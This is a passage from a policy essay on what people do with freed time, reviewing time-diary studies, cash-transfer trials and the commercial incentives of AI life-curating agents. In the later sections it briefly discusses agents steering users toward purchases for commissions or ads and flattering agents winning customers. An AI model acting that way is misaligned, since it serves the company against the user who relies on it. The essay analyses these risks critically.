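In the 2004–7 diaries, young men without jobs had nearly 30 more hours of leisure a week than those with jobs. In 2014–17, they spent seven more hours at a computer than those with jobs, but less than two more on the activities in the bottom row, which would include Dorota's cello, and slightly less time with other people. Most of the remaining hours presumably went to television and sleep.

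The men without jobs may always have preferred computers more than the men with jobs did. Aguiar and colleagues therefore compared groups whose free time had changed by different amounts, for instance because the 2008 recession hit some industries and states harder than others. They estimate that when young men's leisure rises by 1%, their recreational computing rises by about 2.5%, television by 1.2% and socializing by 0.5%. They call an activity that grows faster than total leisure a "leisure luxury". Their strictest comparison lowers the estimate for computing to about 1.5%, which is still the highest of the activities they studied.

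This is probably the paper's most important result for a post-labor world, because it concerns what people do with the time they gain when they lose a job. But it applies mainly to young men. For older men and for women, computing was only a modest luxury. The diaries also end in 2017, before short-video apps became as common as they are now.

### Do games pull people out of work?

Aguiar and colleagues are better known for claiming that better games gave young men a reason to work less. Between 2004–7 and 2014–17, these men's paid work fell by 1.8 hours a week and their recreational computing rose by 2.7 hours. In their model, the men's extra leisure explains a little over a third of the rise in computing. They attribute the rest to better technology, and calculate that it cut working hours by about 2%, nearly half of the total decline, by making free time more attractive.

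*Xboxes and Ex-workers?* (Kimbrough, 2019), a response to an earlier version of the paper, draws a different conclusion from the same survey. It found that gaming had mostly replaced television and films, so total screen time had not grown. If games had drawn men out of work, those who had recently left a job should have shown a stronger taste for gaming than those who still had one, but the difference was not significant. The increase in gaming was concentrated among young men living with their parents, whose gaming rose from about two hours a week to more than six, while other young men stayed under three. Kimbrough thinks it became more acceptable for men in their early twenties without jobs to play games, and that employers' falling demand for their labor more likely caused the decline in their work.

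Kimbrough's explanation of why young men work less seems more convincing than that of Aguiar and colleagues. The effect of technology that Aguiar and colleagues calculate depends heavily on their model, and changing norms would produce much the same time-diary data. But the dispute matters less if automation has already eliminated the jobs, because people would then be out of work whether or not anything tempted them to leave. In both papers, young men without jobs spend a lot of their time on screens.

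Money from relatives may have made this possible. Among young men without jobs, the share living with a parent or close relative rose from 46% in 2000 to 67% in 2015, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. A dividend would make it possible for people whose parents don't have room for them.

Americans in general, not just men without jobs, spend much of their leisure on screens. Those aged 15 and over have about five hours and ten minutes of leisure a day and spend 51% of it watching video, according to PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time for a fourth* (2026), which reports a trade body's analysis of official figures. They read for 16 minutes a day. Dorota was already watching the man with the sideboard before her free year, so she would default to the feed if nothing else filled the time.

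### Money without conditions

People who lose their jobs usually lose income as well. Cash trials separate the two by giving people money and letting them decide how much to work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest such trial in the United States by amount paid out. The trial randomly assigned 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month. The larger payment was worth about 40% of the average household's income.

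Recipients worked 1 to 2 hours a week less than the control group, and their participation in the labor market fell by 3.9 percentage points. They recorded their time in a phone app two days a month, and most of the freed time went to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement, and found no significant change in time spent with others. Recipients' well-being was higher than the control group's in the first year, then fell back to the same level.

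The average recipient gained too little free time to take up something like the cello, so this doesn't clearly show what people do when they are free to choose. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, an account by the organization behind the study, puts the reduction in work at about twelve minutes a day, nine from people's main work and three from other jobs.

The average also combines people who changed nothing with a few who changed a great deal. If four recipients in every hundred gave up a 35-hour job and the rest carried on as before, average working time would fall by 1.4 hours a week, which is about what the trial found. If each of those four then spent five hours a week on a new pursuit, the whole group's average time on such pursuits would rise by less than two minutes a day, which the trial might well miss. So the results show that cash didn't lead low-paid workers in general to take up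 hobbies, but they are much weaker evidence about the few who stopped working.

OpenResearch's interviews describe some of those people. Nathan cut his 50-hour week in half and spent the time with his four-year-old son, fishing, gardening and fixing cars. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week and wanted to start a music company, took a break and told the interviewers, "I haven't really been doing anything but playing a game really, but it's good." Someone who has been working 72 hours a week may need a few months of games, even if his time looks wasted in a time diary and Nathan's looks well spent. An agent that sent Shawn to an eel count in the first week would have misjudged what he needed.

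A German trial had much more positive results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports on 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years and a control group of 1,580. All lived alone and were aged 21 to 40 when the trial began. Recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the control group, and their sense of purpose by 0.25. They also slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Eighteen months after the last payment, nearly all the improvement in overall well-being remained.

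The German recipients kept their jobs and still worked about 40 hours a week on average, according to the broadcaster DW. Bohmann and colleagues think this probably contributed to the benefits, so the trial can't show how people would do with the money and no work. It suggests that financial security can change how people use the free time they already have, even without a curator to guide them.

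Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American results were weaker because the payments there went to households averaging three people, so each recipient had less control over the money. Germany also has broader health insurance and a stronger safety net. These explanations are reasonable but untested. The German study had only 107 recipients, so its estimates are less precise, and they rely on what people said about themselves. More than two million people had applied for the money, so the control group might have been disappointed. Bohmann and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the results.

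Advocates interpret the wider evidence on cash even more favorably. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 American pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. Its evidence ranges from randomized trials to participants' own accounts, and figures without a control group can mislead. In the OpenResearch trial, the share of recipients with jobs rose from 58% to 72%, but the control group's share rose from 59% to 74% as the pandemic receded.

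All these recipients also lived among people with jobs, and they knew when the money would stop. A recipient who wanted company on a weekday morning would have found most of her friends at work. Few people would give up a career for three years of payments, and participants in the American trial began looking harder for jobs in the final year.

### Retirees and lottery winners

In some ways, retirees live closer to a post-labor world than anyone else. Many have a secure income, few people blame them for not working, and their friends are often retired too. If free time, money and company were enough to fill a life with projects and people, we should see it in how retirees spend their time.

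Americans aged 65 to 74 had 6.5 hours of leisure a day in 2024, compared with 3.8 hours for those aged 35 to 44, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025). The Bureau's *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026) reports that people aged 65 and over spent less time socializing and communicating than people aged 55 to 64, many of whom still had jobs (about 34 minutes a day compared with 40), but more time "relaxing and thinking" (34 minutes compared with 22).

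Age could explain this, because older people are more likely to be ill or widowed, and the figures compare different people instead of following the same ones into retirement. The effect of retirement on well-being is also hard to isolate, because poor health causes some people to retire and would have made them less happy anyway. People who hated their jobs gain more from retiring than people who loved their colleagues. Dorota is 46, could have forty years to fill, and doesn't feel she has finished a career.

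Lottery winners can be any age, and a large prize can replace a wage for life, but winners tend not to give up work altogether. Vivalt and colleagues judge that work fell more in their own trial, by about 5 to 6%, than in two of the main lottery studies, but less than in a third one. Some winners may want to keep what a job gives them besides pay, and others may just want the salary as well as the prize, but neither group could choose to keep a paid job in a post-labor world.

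Most of the lottery studies that Bohmann and colleagues summarize found that winners were more satisfied with their lives, though one found no change. The results for mental health range from better to possibly worse. Bohmann and colleagues suspect that monthly payments do more good than a single large sum, because people get used to a windfall and then have to manage it. If they are right, the dividend is better for Dorota than a jackpot would be.

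People who play lotteries aren't typical of the population. Studies of them have also relied largely on official records of income and employment, which can show that a winner earned less the next year but not how he spent his time.

### Plans and what came of them

To learn what people would do without a job, it is better to ask those who already live without one, and then check what they do. Employed people have to imagine the answer, usually while tired and with a list of things they have been putting off.

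The American cash trial made that comparison for one ambition, starting a business. Recipients were more likely than the control group to have an idea for a business or to expect to start one within five years. The share who actually started one did not rise significantly, though the data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.8 percentage points. The effect seemed to grow over time and fell just short of significance in the third year. Some of the plans may have needed more time than the trial allowed.

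In Marienthal the gap was wider. The researchers asked 57 adults about their plans for the future while recording their life stories. Only 15 had any, mostly to leave the village, and only one of them had acted on their plans. When the team offered a pair of new trousers for the best essay on "How I see my future", only 15 young people entered. The apprentices among them described particular careers, while an unemployed young man wrote about the collapse of capitalism and said almost nothing about himself.

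The essays suggest that what people want depends partly on what they are already doing. An apprentice tailor can picture becoming a cutter because he works beside one. If wants do form this way, people who have been out of work for years would be the least able to tell an agent what they hope to become, although asking them that is the most promising thing an agent can offer. An agent might learn more by asking them early, or by getting them to try something before it asks.

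Opinions about AI don't predict behavior much better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most of the American public did not expect AI to improve people's decisions or relationships, which suggests that few would want software to choose how they spend their lives. Yet most people in the British advice trial said they had followed a chatbot's advice. Taking advice is far less than letting an agent plan a free year, but people could easily come to rely on an agent's suggestions without deciding to.

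### How large is the gap, and for whom?

A rough estimate from young men's time diaries suggests that curators could make a large difference to people's projects by redirecting a few hours a week. Without a job, young men spend about seven more hours a week at a computer and less than two more on reading, exercise, music and hobbies. If an agent moved four hours a week from the computer to those other activities, the increase in them would more than triple, and the men would still have eight hours a week at the computer. Four hours is enough for a weekly group and a few practice sessions.

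Some of those screen hours are not part of the gap, because people also play games with friends and talk to their families online. A diary that records only "computer" doesn't show whether the evening was lonely or sociable. Whether four hours of cello are better than four hours of games is also partly a matter of opinion, as the dispute between Wolf and the liberals showed. The safest target for an agent is time that people themselves regret, but diaries don't usually record that.

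Several kinds of people would gain little from an agent that curates projects. Parents of small children and people caring for relatives have few empty hours, like the women of Marienthal, and might prefer an agent that found them an hour's help and someone to talk to. Others know what they want and lack only the money. Tara, a participant in the OpenResearch trial, lived on the cash while she completed a year of job training. If an agent were introduced at the same time as a dividend, people could easily credit the agent with changes like hers, so a fair test would compare people who have both with people who have only the dividend.

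The best candidates for an agent's help are people like Dorota, who have an income, free days and a wish they have never acted on. If an agent rents the instrument and finds the group, she will probably go. People with the emptiest days may be much harder to reach. The teenagers in Marienthal stayed away from a free gym course in their own village, and there is no evidence that a notification would have brought them in. Early users are also likely to be people who already have plans, so an agent's first results will probably look better than what it could achieve for people who have stopped making plans.

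## Proposals for loyal agents, competition and user control

The eel count is free and doesn't advertise, so most companies that might supply Dorota's agent would earn very little by sending her there. They would earn more if she took up a project she had to buy equipment for. Many proposals for better agents try to remove this conflict of interest. Others address problems that would remain even if nobody made money from her choices.

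### What a company earns from someone's free year

Meta wants most people to use Muse for free. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said businesses would pay a fee on the transactions Muse helps with, while people who want the best models would subscribe. Users could also choose to let Muse personalize the posts and ads they see in Meta's other apps. Shopping is already Muse's most common use. More than a quarter of its users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200.

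OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that ads fund the cheaper ChatGPT plans, Free and Go, and that Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages. The Plus and Pro plans have no ads. They cost $20 and $200 a month in early 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*. OpenAI's Dots agents have so far come only with ad-free plans like these, so subscriptions pay for them.

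That could change, because ChatGPT's advertising business is growing fast. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it was earning at a rate of $3 billion a year just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as learning a language or planning a renovation. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction for the ad space. A music shop could therefore pay to appear beside a chat about taking up the cello.

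Meta's August letter adds an auction for computing power. People who want more than the free version would pay the auction price, and the capacity would go to "whatever people collectively find most valuable."

The table uses invented numbers to compare a company's yearly earnings from three projects. The workshop is for restoring furniture at home, which Dorota might well enjoy after all those videos.

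| | Eel count | Cello group | Home workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorota's spending on the project | $60 | $600 | $3,000 |
| Her conversations with the agent | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| Income from a 3% commission | $1.80 | $18 | $90 |
| Income from ads, at 5 cents a conversation | $2.50 | $7.50 | $25 |
| Profit on extra computing, at 2 cents a conversation | $1 | $3 | $10 |
| Profit on a $20 monthly subscription, if each conversation costs 10 cents to run | $235 | $225 | $190 |

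Commissions, ads and sales of computing power all favor the workshop, commissions most strongly. A flat subscription slightly favors the eel count, because Dorota costs the company nothing while she is at the river. But if she is happily busy, she may decide she no longer needs an agent and not renew, so the company has a reason to make itself hard to do without. The subscription would also take $240 a year out of her dividend.

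The auction has another problem in a post-labor world, since what people will pay depends on how much money they have. If a film studio offers $5 for computing power that Dorota would pay 50 cents for, the studio gets it, even if she needs it more. Meta promises free versions, so she would still have an agent, though perhaps a weaker one.

An incentive doesn't prove that a company acts on it. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But people may keep trusting an agent if they don't notice that its suggestions have shifted. A promise about answers also may not cover what an agent brings up unasked. The fear of losing customers should discourage companies from selling people workshops they never use. It protects the eel count less, because people are unlikely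 to cancel a subscription over a project they have never heard of.

### Agents that answer to their users

Lazar proposes "attention guardians", agents that filter what reaches a person without tracking everyone's behavior. A conventional recommender learns what a video is about, and who will like it, by comparing the clicks of millions of people. A language model can instead read a description of the cello group and what Dorota says she wants, and judge whether they match. Because this doesn't require a giant platform's data, a small company could offer a guardian, or Dorota could run her own. Lazar would let the guardian be modestly paternalistic, provided it was open about this.

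Lazar and colleagues divide the system into four parts: a description of the user's values that she can correct, a record of what she has already seen, a way to find candidates, and a model that ranks them. They cite studies in which recommenders that used written profiles did about as well as a standard statistical method. They accept that language models have not yet shown they can represent one person's values stably over a long period, which an agent for life projects would have to do. They also see no easy way to reduce the effort the system demands of users.

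Doing without other people's data also has a drawback, because a guardian with no records of other adult beginners couldn't tell Dorota whether they usually keep going. People could volunteer such records, so collecting them wouldn't require surveillance, but someone would have to organize it.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) focus on whom an agent works for. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They argue that today's platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves, and they expect "platform agents" to do the same by default. Platform companies already have users and data, and they want a return on the billions they have invested. An "agent advocate" would act only for its user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

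Kapoor and colleagues think this requires public action of three kinds:

- Governments should fund capable open models and affordable computing power, so that advocates don't depend on a rival's goodwill.
- Common standards should let agents communicate across companies and carry credentials that identify who is responsible for them.
- Competition regulators should stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

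They also propose independent clearinghouses to check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. Their plan is attractive partly because advocates could take over the tedious work of coordinating people. Eight agents in Dorota's town could find eight volunteers for the river without going through a company.

Kapoor and colleagues base their argument on how platforms have behaved, since nobody has compared advocates with platform agents in a trial. Their prediction looks right so far. Meta has chosen a go-between's business model, charging businesses for transactions. It also plans a version of Muse whose contents even Meta can't see. That would satisfy part of what Kapoor and colleagues want, but an agent can keep Dorota's information private and still recommend a shop because the shop pays.

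Kapoor and colleagues concede that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, that earlier attempts to decentralize technology have often failed, and that a company that builds advocates could later change its mind. They also accept that no one yet knows how to make an AI system reliably loyal. Loyalty also wouldn't settle which of a person's wants an agent should serve, since Derek's assistant was entirely loyal when it kept him at poetry he hated.

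### A legal duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want the law to require loyalty. Jack Balkin compares companies that hold people's data to doctors and lawyers, and calls them "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Under such a duty, Dorota could sue if her agent steered her to a workshop for the commission.

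The best evidence on fiduciary duties comes from financial advice. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared annuity sales across American states with different rules, and found that a fiduciary duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. The duty would be harder to enforce on an agent that suggests projects, because a court can't calculate the return on a year of free time as it can on an annuity. A judge could punish a hidden payment, but would struggle to decide whether a loyal agent would have mentioned a particular project.

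Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company living on advertising can't put its users first without failing its shareholders, so courts would probably interpret the duty weakly. A narrower rule that banned anyone except the user from paying for an agent's suggestions would avoid some of this problem. Britain introduced a similar rule at the end of 2012, when it banned commissions from product providers for new retail investment advice. Regulators later worried that people with small savings were going without advice. A ban for agents could similarly leave people living on a dividend without an agent, unless the public paid for a basic one.

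### Changing agents, or asking several

Even a disloyal agent would be hard to leave after ten years. Kapoor and colleagues expect switching agents to be harder than leaving a website, because an agent that knows its user can serve them much better than a new one. *Portable memory* would let Dorota move what her agent knows about her to a competitor.

European and British data protection law already gives people a right to take the data they provided to one company and move it elsewhere. European regulators interpret this right as covering records of a person's activity but not the company's conclusions about them. Dorota could therefore take her messages, but perhaps not the agent's finding that she stops practicing when she has no one to play with, which might be the most useful thing in the file.

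Portability could also carry over old mistakes. A new agent that imported records from her warehouse years might keep suggesting logistics courses, so she should be able to leave parts of the record behind. Her message history also includes what her sister wrote, and her sister has not agreed to have it transferred.

Competition could help people who stay as well as people who leave. Meta's letter argues that many agents with different owners would check one another, and that this would work better if several companies' models had different values. For suggestions, the benefit depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of mentioning the eel count. If their suggestions are independent, the chance that at least one mentions it is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they all produce the same list, it is still 10%. Researchers have found similarities between companies'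 models, so the true figure would probably be well below 65%.

What the agents compete on also matters. Companies that run feeds have competed for years, mostly for attention. In Sharma and colleagues' study, people tended to rate the risky conversations higher than ordinary ones, so a flattering agent might well take customers from a candid one. Competition seems more likely to improve prices and privacy than to widen anyone's range of options.

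### Flourishing as the user defines it

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that most work on AI alignment tries to prevent harm, but that a system can avoid every listed harm and still flatter or distract its users. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to also train and test systems for supporting human flourishing. This covers things such as health, purpose, character and close relationships, with individuals and communities deciding what counts.

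Their main safeguard against paternalism is consent. Dorota could authorize an agent to hold her to her longer-term goals, or choose one that simply follows instructions. They reject letting a company set those goals for her. The agent's memory would separate impulsive requests from lasting projects and prioritize the projects. They write that such memory systems could act as "curators of the user's flourishing", which is very close to the role Dorota's agent would play.

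They would judge an agent partly by whether it is a scaffold or a crutch. A scaffold helps people finish a task while building the skill to do it alone. Dorota's agent would do well on this test if after a year she could find a duet partner without it, and badly if she no longer knew how to look. This is a better measure than satisfaction because someone can check it by watching what she does.

The proposal is a research agenda with little supporting evidence. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that current tests of flourishing mostly score single answers, and they call for studies that follow people over time. They also describe a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for one of Anthropic's models. The model showed less bias and performed equally well on standard tests. The project shows that the public can help choose a model's principles, but it does not show that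 doing so improved anyone's life.

Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an agent may resist what someone asks for. "User-authored" flourishing is also difficult for someone like Dorota, who is still working out what she values. An agent that gives priority to her stated goals could lock them in. It could reduce that risk by treating each goal as provisional and asking her about it again on a date she had chosen.

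### Four rules for designers

Companies could adopt some safeguards without new institutions or laws. The simplest is a rule that the person writes the goal and the agent helps. The experiment on AI-written goals supports this rule only indirectly.

People should also be able to edit what an agent infers about them. Tempo's users could do this, but the study was too short to show whether editing led to better suggestions. Since few people bother with settings, an agent might get more corrections by asking a single well-timed question, such as whether Dorota still wants to play the cello.

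A third rule is that some suggestions should come from outside the agent. The library could keep a public list of the town's 200 groups, and the agent could pass on one at random each week, without repeats. Dorota would hear of every group within four years, including the eel count, whatever the agent had concluded about her. Most of these suggestions would be useless to her, and she might start ignoring them. The list would also need protection from businesses posing as clubs. None of the experiments described earlier tested this rule, although it would be easy to try.

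Finally, the agent and its user should review past choices at set times. Laukkonen and colleagues want training data that would teach models to revisit important decisions, and Ji's requirement of counterfactual reparation calls for a record of the alternatives. Twice a year, Dorota's agent could show her what she had accepted, what she had refused and what it had left out. This rule is also untested, and it relies on the judgment of someone the agent has influenced, so Dorota might do better to go through the list with her sister.

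### What the law covers

Existing law protects Dorota best against suggestions that someone has secretly paid for. Consumer law in the EU and the UK restricts hidden advertising, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against it as a deceptive practice. If five groups had paid for places on her list, the company would probably have to tell her.

The law on manipulation is narrower. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposely manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which might cover someone who has just lost her job. But it would be hard to argue that spending ten contented years watching television is a significant harm, and an agent could lead her to do that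 without deceiving her.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. But the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, so an agent that makes private suggestions may not qualify. An agent that searches the web might come under the rules for very large search engines. Recommendations without profiling would make little sense for an agent, since its value comes from what it has learned about its user.

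Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2025 that the United States was very unlikely to pass a federal law comparable to the AI Act. Some states have passed laws on AI companions. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide and notices that the companion is not human. California requires the notice where people might otherwise be misled. A chatty personal agent might count as a companion under these laws, but the laws don't govern which pursuits it recommends. Britain's Online Safety Act is mostly about illegal content and the protection of children, so it would do little for an adult whose agent steered her toward lawful television shows.

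These rules cover hidden payments, deception and serious harm much better than they do an honest agent that gradually narrows someone's life. Some of that gap is probably desirable, because a regulator who judged the cello better than television would be ranking ways of life, as liberals such as Dworkin feared. Lawmakers could require transparency without making that judgment. The Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest platforms. A similar rule for agents would let researchers check whether everyone in Dorota's town was getting the same few suggestions.
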